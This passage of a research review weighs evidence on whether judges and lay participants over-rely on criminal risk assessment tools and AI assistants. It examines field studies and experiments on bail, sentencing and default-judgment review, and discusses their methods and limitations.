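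A study's result can depend on what researchers assume about the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined how many of 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than the city's risk tool. They first assumed that none of the detained defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, and then that all of them would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

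They narrowed the range by using the court's practice of assigning judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and those defendants' later behaviour indicated how similar defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. A cruder method is to assume that detained people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this ignores any information the judge had that was not included in the score. If a judge detained one of two men with equal scores because he had threatened a witness, the other man's good behaviour is a poor guide to how the detained man would have behaved.

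Sentencing adds a further difficulty because prison may change the outcome researchers want to measure. Someone who leaves prison after five years is older and may be more or less inclined to crime than before, so researchers cannot tell from his later record what he would have done on probation.

The other aims of sentencing also make it hard to identify a judge's mistaken predictions. The law in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so the researchers could judge decisions by that standard. They compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, which kept a preference for leniency from looking like a mistaken prediction. Sentencing has no single standard, so if many of the people a judge diverts from prison reoffend, the judge may have predicted poorly or may have thought their crimes did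 not deserve prison.

There is also no agreed correct sentence. One careful judge might give a burglar probation and another might give the same burglar two years in prison, and nobody could prove either wrong. Without a correct decision for each case, researchers cannot calculate a commission error rate.

One way around this is to look for scores that are wrong by the tool's own rules. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where a software fault caused a risk tool to display some incorrect scores. They recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and found that hotline workers were less likely to follow recommendations when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval. Researchers could run the same test on judges without agreeing on the right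 sentence. However, the test would detect only miscalculated scores, and a correctly calculated score can still be a very inaccurate estimate of a defendant's risk.

### How court differs from the laboratory

Because direct evidence is so hard to get, much depends on whether the laboratory findings hold for judges, who are a different group doing a different task. The table compares a typical automation experiment with the work of a court.

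| Feature | Laboratory | Court | Transfer to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continuous monitoring for faults | One score for each case | Less likely |
| Checking the advice | Often possible at once | Possible for the record, not for the forecast | Unclear |
| Feedback | Sometimes immediate | Rare, mostly about people released | More likely for high scores |
| Workload | Often several tasks at once | One case at a time, often in a hurry | More likely in busy courts |
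| Accountability | Usually slight | Appeals, publicity and sometimes elections | Less likely, unless the score protects the judge from blame |
| Opposing lawyers | None | Often present, and able to dispute a score | Less likely where they take part |
| Written reasons | Rare | More common at sentencing | Less likely if writing them prompts a check |

The type of task may be the most important difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that automation bias research has mostly used diagnostic tasks, in which a person could in principle find out the truth at the time. For example, a person can check whether an engine is on fire. Nobody can know when a judge makes a decision whether the defendant will reoffend, and even the best forecast will sometimes be wrong. In prediction tasks, researchers have more often reported algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.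 That gives some reason to expect judges to under-use risk scores. But forecasts are also hard to verify, and laboratory studies found more automation bias when checking was difficult.

Feedback could make judges rely on a tool more or less. They are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime than about one who behaves well, so they may become wary of low scores without finding out that some high scores were wrong. In experiments, people checked more after noticing a failure, but judges would rarely notice when a high score was wrong. Some experiments on predicting crime give much better feedback than any court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think lay people did fairly well in Dressel and Farid's study partly because they got immediate feedback on each prediction, since people predicted considerably worse in later studies without it.

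Handling one case at a time gives judges only limited protection from automation bias. The students in the prescribing experiment had a single task and still followed most of the false alerts. Interruptions and more complex cases did not significantly change the bias. Opposing lawyers cannot prevent automation bias if the judge has decided before they speak, and the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues generally made up their minds from the risk report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender offered little information.

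Judges also simplify their decisions without a machine. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they considered many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. People who decide this way could easily come to depend on a score. But if the score merely replaces the prosecutor's recommendation, the judge may be no less careful than before, and whether errors increase depends on which is more accurate.

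Accountability probably helps, since it reduced automation bias in an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider that result important for elected judges. But a judge can expect much more criticism for releasing a high-scoring defendant who then commits a crime than for detaining a harmless one, so answering to the public may encourage judges to check low scores and follow high ones. Written reasons also have a weakness, because a judge can decide based on a score and then find other facts to justify the decision.

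On balance, a quick bail decision made from a report resembles the laboratory experiments more closely than a contested sentencing hearing does. If bail judges show little automation bias, that is mildly reassuring about sentencing. If they show a lot, sentencing judges might still show less, because they usually have more information and more time. The main reason to doubt this comparison is that risk is only one part of a sentence, so a judge concentrating on the harm to the victim may be glad to leave the forecast to a tool.

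### What overrides and small effects can prove

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi doubt that judges over-rely on risk assessment tools. They cite frequent overrides, small effects on decisions, a randomized trial that found no significant change in error rates, and the declining influence of Virginia's instrument. They think this evidence should ease fears of automation bias, but they call for more studies over longer periods.

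Override rates are good evidence against the claim that judges approve whatever a tool recommends, since such judges would never override it. They are much weaker evidence against commission errors, because they don't show which recommendations the judge rejected. In the worked example, the tool makes 30 wrong recommendations, and the judge overrides 24 recommendations in total. If all 24 overrides fell on wrong recommendations, the judge would follow only six wrong ones, a commission error rate of 20%. If all 24 fell on correct recommendations, the judge would follow all 30 wrong ones, a rate of 100%. The judge's rate without the tool was 40%, so commission errors could have fallen or risen sharply with the same number of overrides.

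Judges who override a tool often may not do so well. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 18% of recommendations overall and 54% of recommendations to detain, but 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The recommendations still clearly influenced the judges, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the tool's advice changed from release to detention.

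These results support Dyevre and Shahvaroughi in one respect, because they suggest that most of these judges relied on the tool too little. The evidence for this is the poor quality of the overrides. Their frequency alone could not have shown it. The results do not rule out commission errors, because all the judges had the tool and the study cannot show how they would have decided the same cases without it.

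Small average effects are also hard to interpret. The tool in the worked example raises accuracy by three points, because it adds nine correct decisions but also six errors. A trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of significance, and the randomized trial had 1,891 in total. About 95 wrong recommendations in each group would be enough to detect the 20-point rise in commission errors, if the researchers could tell which recommendations were wrong.

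## Experiments with lay people in the judge's role

Experimenters can deliberately give people a wrong score and compare them with people who decide the same cases without a score, which no court can do with real defendants. Judges are few and busy, so researchers have usually run these experiments on members of the public, who read short case descriptions online and answer in the judge's place for a small payment. Most of the studies concern bail or reoffending in general. One uses the records of sentenced offenders. In another, participants choose between prison and a suspended sentence, and in the one closest to the laboratory work, they decide on guilt.

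### Predictions with an ordinary risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real felony defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial if released. A randomly chosen group also saw estimates from a risk instrument that Green and Chen had built to resemble those used in courts. The instrument had an AUC of 0.67. Green and Chen did not add errors to its estimates, so any errors were the instrument's own.

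Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the instrument did alone, so they would have done better by copying it. The more confident they were, the less accurate their predictions tended to be, and their opinion of the instrument was unrelated to how well it had performed.

Participants' use of the score varied with the defendant's race. The score pulled their estimates upwards 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones, and participants were 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was black. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested for the same pattern among 531 people and did not find it, so it is uncertain how general the pattern is.

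In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans to predict whether each of 50 defendants from the Broward County data would commit another crime within two years. About three-quarters of the participants had served on a jury. After making a prediction, they saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer. They changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

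The figure of 7.6% understates the advice's influence, because participants already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases. In the 1,458 cases where they initially disagreed, they switched to its answer 340 times, or 23%. That is still modest, given that they were less accurate than the program.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that advice had more effect when it predicted no reoffending, but their results are poor evidence that people accept low scores more readily than high ones. They based the conclusion on the number of changed answers, since participants switched to predicting no reoffending 260 times and to predicting reoffending 130 times. But participants had expected far more reoffending than the program did, which gave them many more chances to move towards leniency. The program contradicted 1,149 of their predictions of reoffending and only 309 of their predictions of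 no reoffending. Participants changed at most 23% of the contradicted predictions of reoffending to match the program, and at least 26% of the contradicted predictions of no reoffending.

Vaccaro and Waldo compared three groups of 75 people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, who each assessed 40 Broward County defendants. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the real COMPAS scores, and the third saw the scores with a written caution. Accuracy was 54.2% without the score and 51.0% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time. The score did not improve average accuracy, but this could be because people ignored it or because using it corrected some answers and made others wrong.

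### Scores that were wrong on purpose

Vaccaro and Waldo's second experiment addressed that ambiguity by altering the scores. Two groups rated the same defendants, but one saw each COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. The average risk rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the difference in ratings was at least a third of the difference in displayed scores. The share was 57% by Vaccaro and Waldo's own index, averaged over the defendants.

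They call this anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. The result shows that the score influenced people, but it is weaker evidence of over-reliance. Participants had no way of knowing that the scores were altered, and COMPAS had been more accurate than people working alone in the first experiment, so it was reasonable to give the scores substantial weight. The experiment also had no group without a score, so it cannot show how many extra errors the altered scores caused.

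Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) came closer to the laboratory design in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* by giving participants evidence that contradicted the machine. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case they read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, towards guilt or towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

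About half the participants saw the AI's rating straight after the witness statements. They could confirm it or change it to high, medium or low, and then gave their own judgment on a separate screen. The others gave their own judgment first and saw the AI's rating afterwards. Their first judgments show how people decided the same cases without the AI's help.

In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen its rating reached the verdict that the witnesses supported, compared with 36.8% of those who had seen it. The wrong rating thus raised the error rate by 29.4 percentage points, about half the increase that false alerts caused among medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues.

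Few people accepted the wrong rating, however. When they could confirm or change it, 25 of the 150 participants endorsed it and 58 gave the verdict that the witnesses supported. The remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", which made this the most common mistake when the witnesses and the machine disagreed. Agudo and colleagues count "medium" as inaccurate, and under the rules of the task it is, but it is also a fairly sensible response to a system that has been right twice and whose error rate nobody has disclosed.

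The order of events also helps identify the cause. Participants had all the witness statements before they saw the AI's rating, so the rating could not have led them to skip evidence, unless they read carelessly because they knew they would get help. They probably read the statements and then doubted their own conclusion. Skitka's students, by contrast, seem to have made many of their errors because they never looked at the gauges.

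In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its rating judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain. Agudo and colleagues registered their plan in advance, removed the ambiguous statements and increased the number of cases to nine, three of which had a wrong rating. They also asked participants for their own judgment on a scale from 0 to 100.

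| Average rating of guilt when the AI was wrong | Before seeing the AI's rating | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses pointed to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Witnesses pointed to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |

The wrong rating moved judgments by nine or ten points, but the average judgments stayed well on the side that the witnesses supported. When the AI was right, its rating made no significant difference, probably because the evidence was already so clear. Just under a quarter of participants accepted at least one of the three wrong ratings. Clear evidence therefore reduced the effect of wrong ratings but did not eliminate it, and the evidence in most real files is less clear than it was here.

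Agudo and colleagues modelled their two-button screen on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They contrast their participants' low acceptance of wrong ratings with a report that these officials depart from RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. But the 3.2% covers every case, while the experimental figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong.

### Giving one's own answer first

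Agudo and colleagues' results mostly count against the idea that people resist a wrong rating better if they commit to an answer before seeing it. The researchers had expected this effect, which would follow if an early rating acts as an anchor. In the first experiment, people who judged first were 66.2% accurate before they saw the wrong rating, but they largely lost this advantage once they had seen it and could confirm or change their answer. Their accuracy fell to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the 34.2% among people who saw the rating first. In the second experiment, 31.3% and 29.5% of the two groups got all three wrongly rated cases right after seeing the rating.

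Fogliato and colleagues found that people ended up closer to a risk instrument's estimate when they recorded their own before seeing it. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk assessed people sentenced in Pennsylvania and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested within three years. For 25 offenders, they also saw the instrument's estimate. The instrument was right about 66% of the time, and the researchers planted no errors in it. Some participants saw its estimate together with the offender's profile, while others recorded their own estimate first and could then revise it.

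People who recorded an estimate before seeing the instrument's figure ended up an average of 13.3 percentage points from it, compared with 16.1 points for people who saw it from the start. They may have ended up closer because a separate prompt to reconsider draws attention to the score, which people may pass over when they read everything together. They also said they had revised their estimates more often because of the instrument. Accuracy was almost the same, at 57.6% for those who recorded an estimate first and 57.4% for the others.

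Other experiments also support having people make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's. Green and Chen (2019) tested this on bail predictions in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants who gave an estimate before seeing the score were more accurate than those who saw the score first or never saw one. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though they still sometimes did.

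Courts therefore have no firm basis for expecting that judges will reject wrong scores if they write down their own estimate before seeing the tool's score. But the practice would give researchers the judge's initial estimate, which court records don't include.

### Warnings about the tool

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings that the Wisconsin court required in *State v. Loomis*. They gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases with known outcomes and asked them to estimate each defendant's likelihood of reoffending and decide whether to grant bail. The machine advice was genuine, with no planted errors. The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who did reoffend.

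The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the warnings into plain language and added that the machine's accuracy was low. Vaccaro and Waldo also found no significant benefit from their written caution, a single sentence about possible bias against minority offenders. Accuracy was 53.5% with the caution and 51.0% with the score alone.

A warning that leaves decisions unchanged has not necessarily failed. If people already give a score too little weight, as they did in several of these experiments, a warning that made them trust it less would make their decisions worse. A useful warning would help people reject wrong scores while still accepting right ones. The Wisconsin warnings are unlikely to do that, because they apply equally to every score.

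### An AI against a human judge

People might defer to a machine no more than they would to any other authority. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested this in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. Participants read about a murder and rated their preferred sentence from 1 (suspended) to 8 (prison). In every case, a human judge had recommended one of these two outcomes and an AI had recommended the other.

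It made no significant difference which of them had recommended prison. The facts of the case mattered far more. In the first experiment, with 787 people in the analysis, the average rating was 5.20 for a woman who had killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him, and 3.43 for a woman who had killed a husband who beat her. The second experiment, which had 860 people and concerned a man who had killed his mother, gave a similar result.

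Watamura and colleagues conclude that participants deferred to the AI and the judge equally, but participants may have ignored both. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because they had no group without recommendations and none in which the judge and the AI agreed. The researchers also could not count errors, because neither recommendation was right or wrong. The results do suggest that an AI has no special authority over a sentence when an experienced judge openly disagrees with it. Such disagreement is rare in court, because the judge who receives a risk score usually decides alone.

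### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what researchers measured. Fogliato and colleagues asked the same people for a percentage and for a yes-or-no prediction. After seeing the instrument's estimate, participants moved their percentages 37% of the way towards it, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers. Their agreement with the instrument on those answers rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. The yes-or-no answers alone would have suggested a small effect, much as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found, and the percentages alone would have suggested a large one, as Vaccaro and Waldo found in their second experiment. Likewise, the warnings that Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested changed people's estimates but not their bail decisions.

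The gap between predicting rearrest and making the actual decision is wider for sentencing. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with what Pennsylvania judges had done. With each step up the state's scale of offence seriousness, the odds that the judge had chosen incarceration rose by 63%, but the odds that a participant predicted rearrest rose by only 5%. Judges had incarcerated 68% of drug offenders charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanors, although the two groups had similar rearrest rates (47% and 45%). A risk score could considerably change the forecast of a judge who gives this much weight to seriousness without changing the sentence.

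Planted errors make the influence of a score easier to see. Genuine scores often match what people would have predicted anyway, so most answers stay the same whether or not people rely on the score, whereas an altered score creates disagreement in every case. Planted errors are therefore better for showing that people can be misled, while genuine scores give a better idea of how much an ordinary instrument changes predictions overall.

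Feedback seems to explain less. In a second study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. The feedback did not change how likely they were to follow the program, even when most of its early predictions were wrong. In the laboratory, people who noticed a failure usually checked the aid more closely, but they had been relying heavily on an aid that seldom failed. The participants in this study relied little on the program, which they knew was wrong about a third of the time. Each version of the study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

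Incentives had a clearer effect, but only when they rewarded agreement with the program. In a third study, also with 20 people in each version, the same researchers paid participants for correct predictions, or fined them more heavily for one type of mistake than for the other. Neither scheme changed how often participants revised their answers after seeing the advice. They revised about twice as often when the researchers paid them for agreeing with the program and fined them for wrongly departing from it. A judge who fears blame for overruling a score has a similar incentive.

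### Lay people as substitutes for judges

Agudo and colleagues used lay participants because they were easier to recruit, and cited later work by Green and Chen as evidence that lay people and professionals behave alike with risk assessment tools. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did so because they could not ethically experiment on real bail decisions. They also argued against giving judges hypothetical cases, because judges differ in their experience with the tools, the kinds of case they know and the attitudes of their local courts.

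The last argument is not very convincing, because assigning judges to conditions at random would balance those differences on average, just as it does for lay people. In the first study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, each participant also served as their own comparison. Finding enough judges is harder than dealing with the differences between them.

Experiments with lay people are most useful for showing that a mechanism can operate. Agudo and colleagues show that a wrong machine rating can change a person's verdict even after they have seen all the evidence. This result does not obviously depend on ignorance of the law, and Vaccaro and Waldo expected judges to behave similarly because earlier experiments had found anchoring in judges too. Fogliato and colleagues say they would not be surprised if judges' risk predictions followed much the same pattern as their participants' predictions.

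The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, half of the assessments took ten seconds or less, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who began the study failed a check on whether they were reading the profiles. Watamura and colleagues excluded more than half of their participants for similar reasons. The remaining participants had only a paragraph or a few statements to read, heard no lawyers and gave no written reasons. Some hurried participants may copy a score to save effort while others overlook it, so it is unclear whether more careful readers would follow wrong scores more or less often.

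Small effects in these studies are no safer to apply to judges than large ones. Participants who barely used the program had just read that it was wrong for 32% of defendants, and they had nothing to lose by ignoring it. A judge who has worked with such a program for years, and would have to defend a release that went badly, might treat the same score very differently.

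## Experiments with judges and other legal professionals

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on risk tools with judges than with lay people. At least two teams have compared judges who saw a risk assessment with judges who sentenced the same defendant without one. These judges had more expertise than lay participants, but they had no more at stake because both teams used invented defendants.

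### A risk assessment and the defendant's class

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, recruited 340 judges with experience of criminal sentencing. Each judge read one version of a case about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose probation, jail or prison. In some versions he was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Half of the versions also included a risk assessment, which gave both men the same scores. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary with long extracts from the article, gives the results:

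| Chance of jail or prison | Without the risk assessment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| More affluent defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% |

The assessment made judges about 15 percentage points more likely to incarcerate the poorer man and about 15 points less likely to incarcerate the more affluent one. If the groups were the same size, the overall incarceration rate was 52.7% without the assessment and 52.8% with it, so the assessment would have appeared to have no effect in a study that ignored class.

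This is good evidence of influence, but it does not show over-reliance. The defendant was fictional, so there was no true outcome to check his score against and no correct sentence. The results also seem inconsistent with judges letting a score replace their own judgment. Both men had the same scores, so judges who simply adopted them should have treated the two men more alike. Instead, a gap of 13.7 points in the poorer man's favour became a gap of 16.8 points against him.

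Skeem and colleagues think that the assessment changed how judges interpreted poverty. A judge thinking about blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse for the crime, while a judge thinking about risk may see it as a reason to expect more crime, and may take an identical score to mean a higher risk. This is plausible, but the researchers had not predicted it. They had tentatively expected class to matter equally with and without the assessment. With about 85 judges in each group, the total swing of 30.5 points has a margin of error of roughly 21 points, so the true effect could be much smaller.

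If the explanation is right, judges may have counted the same disadvantage twice, since some instruments already include education or employment and the judges raised the risk again because the defendant was poor. This mistake has little to do with trusting the tool too much. Green and Chen found something similar among lay people, who responded more strongly to a risk score when the defendant was black.

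The researchers warn that their experiment may overestimate the effect. They chose a borderline case, in which the law allowed either probation or incarceration, and the judges had much less information than they would have in court. The result may not apply to other crimes or to low-risk defendants.

### A rating that matched the description

Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, studied how judges sentence adolescents. They invited 2,450 members of two judges' associations, and 139 judges, nearly all American, completed the experiment and passed its attention checks. The judges read about a teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. In one version he had a history of violence, truancy and suspected gang ties. In the other he was committed to school, had a steady job and regretted the theft. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported" tool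 had rated him high or low risk.

The rating had little effect on where judges would send the high-risk teenager. Of the judges who had his rating, 56.0% recommended a restrictive placement, such as custody or a group home, compared with 48.8% of those who did not, and the difference was not significant. The rating seemed to matter more for treatment, since 96.0% of judges with the rating recommended an intensive programme for him, compared with 78.6% of those without it. The rating changed little for the low-risk teenager. A test of the whole pattern of treatment recommendations fell just short of statistical significance, but judges with the rating agreed with one another significantly more about the high-risk teenager's programme.

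Jonnson and Viljoen found no sign that a "high-risk" label makes judges think worse of a defendant, which is a concern among critics of risk tools. Judges who saw the rating were no more likely to think that the teenage defendant would be a lifelong criminal or that he could not be rehabilitated.

These results are compatible with those of Skeem and colleagues. Only 28 judges saw a rating for the high-risk teenager, and 45 did not, so the margin of error for the placement result is more than 20 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a shift of 15. Judges in the comparison group may also have assumed that somebody had used a tool, because the researchers had just asked them about such tools.

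More importantly for automation bias, the rating always matched the description. Even without the tool, a judge could see that the truant with suspected gang ties was riskier than the teenager with the steady job. The experiment therefore cannot show what judges would have done if the tool had rated the employed teenager as high risk.

### Explaining the tool's recommendation

Designers of decision aids often hope that explanations will help people recognise bad advice. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested one kind of explanation with eight sitting state judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment in bail cases. In video interviews of about an hour, the judges decided an average of 4.4 hypothetical bail cases each and described their reasoning as they went.

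The judges first decided each case with the tool's recommendation. The researchers then showed them a counterfactual explanation, which listed single changes to the defendant's details that would have changed the recommendation. It might show that the tool would have recommended lighter conditions if the defendant had missed court once instead of twice. A judge could then see that the recommendation depended heavily on one event, and ask why the defendant had missed court.

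None of the judges used the explanations in this way. At first they thought the defendant's record had really changed and answered as if they had a new case. When the researchers corrected them, they returned to their original decisions and ignored the explanations, because they saw it as their job to judge the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, and nearly all of them could explain the feature correctly beforehand, but they responded in the same way. One judge did say that a very large change in the recommendation would raise doubts about the tool.

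This misunderstanding could itself lead a judge to detain a defendant because of a hypothetical conviction that the judge mistook for a real one. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training is partly responsible. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, but they do not usually ask how a model would have scored a different person.

The judges also described how they used the tool's ordinary recommendations. One claimed never to look at them in court. Another accepted them when scores were very low or very high, and checked the individual risk factors only for scores in the middle. A third usually adopted the recommendation when it was close to the judge's own view, for consistency. A fourth had been asked to follow the recommendations so that evaluators could test the tool. The second judge's approach saves time, but it would miss the most serious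 errors, such as a very high score based on another man's record.

Eight judges are enough to reveal a problem that the designers had not foreseen. All eight misread the explanations, so the misunderstanding is probably common, although the researchers found some of the judges through referrals, not random sampling. Rarer behaviour is easy to miss in such a small group. If one judge in ten routinely deferred to the tool, a random sample of eight would include no such judge 43% of the time. The study also had no judges who decided without the tool, so it cannot show how much the recommendations changed decisions.

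### Sentences and irrelevant numbers

Psychologists have also tested judges with numbers unrelated to risk tools. In a 2006 experiment, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had German legal professionals throw dice before choosing a sentence in a hypothetical case. The researchers had loaded the dice, and people who threw a higher number chose longer sentences. Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie have reported anchoring in experiments with American judges.

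Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this work as evidence that judges are susceptible to anchoring, and add that Bushway and colleagues (2012) found signs of it in court records. They do not report how large the effects were or whether other researchers have replicated the experiments. The findings make it plausible that a risk score could anchor judges' decisions, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much it would change a sentence.

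Anchoring experiments are only indirect evidence about automation bias. A dice throw contains no information about the case, so any movement towards it is a mistake, whereas a judge should usually give a risk score some weight. The causes can also differ. A judge who reads the whole file but stays too close to the first number on the page is anchoring, and would do the same if a probation officer had written the number. Skipping the file because the computer has already assessed the defendant is automation bias.

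The numbers in anchoring experiments are also usually in the same unit as the answer, such as months in prison. A risk score of 8 out of 10 does not correspond to any particular sentence, so it might anchor a judge's forecast of reoffending much more than it anchors the sentence. A tool that recommended a number of months would probably carry a greater risk of anchoring the sentence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite experiments by Guthrie and colleagues as evidence that judges commit the base-rate fallacy, which means giving too little weight to general statistics when one has details about a particular case. A risk score is a general statistic about people with similar records, so a judge who makes this mistake would rely on it too little, which is the opposite of automation bias.

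### Advice from a machine and from a person

*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals give more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's. The 1,019 people surveyed had experience in law or law enforcement, and most were lawyers, paralegals or police. Only 2.8% (about 29 people) had worked as judges, too few to analyse separately.

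In the first of three experiments, participants estimated the chance that each of eight Broward County defendants would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers attributed the same second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the participant. In 79% of cases, participants moved their own estimate less than halfway towards the second one.

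Participants gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, a small but statistically significant difference. On a second measure, their final estimates were equally close to the advice whether it came from the algorithm or the judge. An earlier study of the general public also found a difference of about 6%, so professional experience did not seem to make people more wary of algorithms.

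Participants' comments about algorithms poorly predicted how much they relied on the algorithms' advice. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Others praised algorithms but gave their advice less weight than average. Laboratory studies had found a similar mismatch.

The algorithm had no such advantage in the sentencing experiment. Participants read about a first offender who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guideline range was 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two years. Participants chose sentences closer to this recommendation when it came from a probation officer or a prosecutor than when it came from an algorithm or an experienced judge. The laboratory work had suggested that an algorithm's recommendation might sometimes influence a judge more than a probation officer's,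 but here the probation officer's had more influence.

This may reflect who gave the advice as much as any distrust of machines. A prosecutor who asks for a short sentence is unusually persuasive, because prosecutors normally ask for long ones. Participants were also less likely to have encountered an algorithm that recommends sentences than one that predicts reoffending. In the remaining experiment, on search warrants, an identification by facial recognition software was about as persuasive as one by an eyewitness.

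Kennedy and colleagues conclude that professionals are willing to use algorithms despite their stated doubts. But they did not measure whether the advice made people more accurate, so the results cannot show whether participants gave the algorithm too much or too little weight.

### What happened when an AI reviewer was wrong

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured errors, but in civil cases and with law students. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court may enter a default judgment for the party that sued. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff must check whether each claim meets the legal requirements, and they spend an average of about four minutes per case.

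The researchers built an assistant that uses a large language model to check seven requirements, such as whether the papers prove the date of the last payment. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the relevant passage in the file. The participants were 66 law students, with no judges or court staff. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Only some students had the assistant. Trained research assistants had already reviewed every case three times, and the majority view served as the correct answer.

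Students with the assistant judged an average of 93.7% of requirements correctly and worked about a quarter faster than students without it, who averaged 88.4%. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time, so roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong. The researchers did not plant any of these errors.

The students who used the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly. These are the extra commission errors that a test of automation bias should detect. They affected only a few cases for each requirement, and the students gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

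Lay people who used risk scores usually did worse than the tool did alone. The law students did slightly better than the assistant on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that they could check its advice. If the assistant gave the wrong date for the last payment, a student could open the cited page and find the right one. A judge could check a defendant's record in the same way but could not check a forecast, so the experiment is mainly relevant to mistakes in the facts a risk score is based on.

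The students also had more than twice as much time per case as court staff and used the assistant in only one session, which gave them little opportunity to become complacent. They were stricter than the court as well. The court had approved the creditor's request for a default judgment in each of 92 cases, although the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented judgment. Staff who already miss such defects might benefit more from the assistant than the students did, or might check its advice less. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study in the Los Angeles court.

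### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges a risk score that the researchers knew was wrong and compared their decisions with those of judges who had no score. Researchers have given lay people deliberately wrong scores, and the law students saw an assistant's real mistakes, but the judges in these experiments saw scores that were either consistent with the file or could not be shown to be wrong. The laboratory studies Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss on how people use risk advice also used lay participants.

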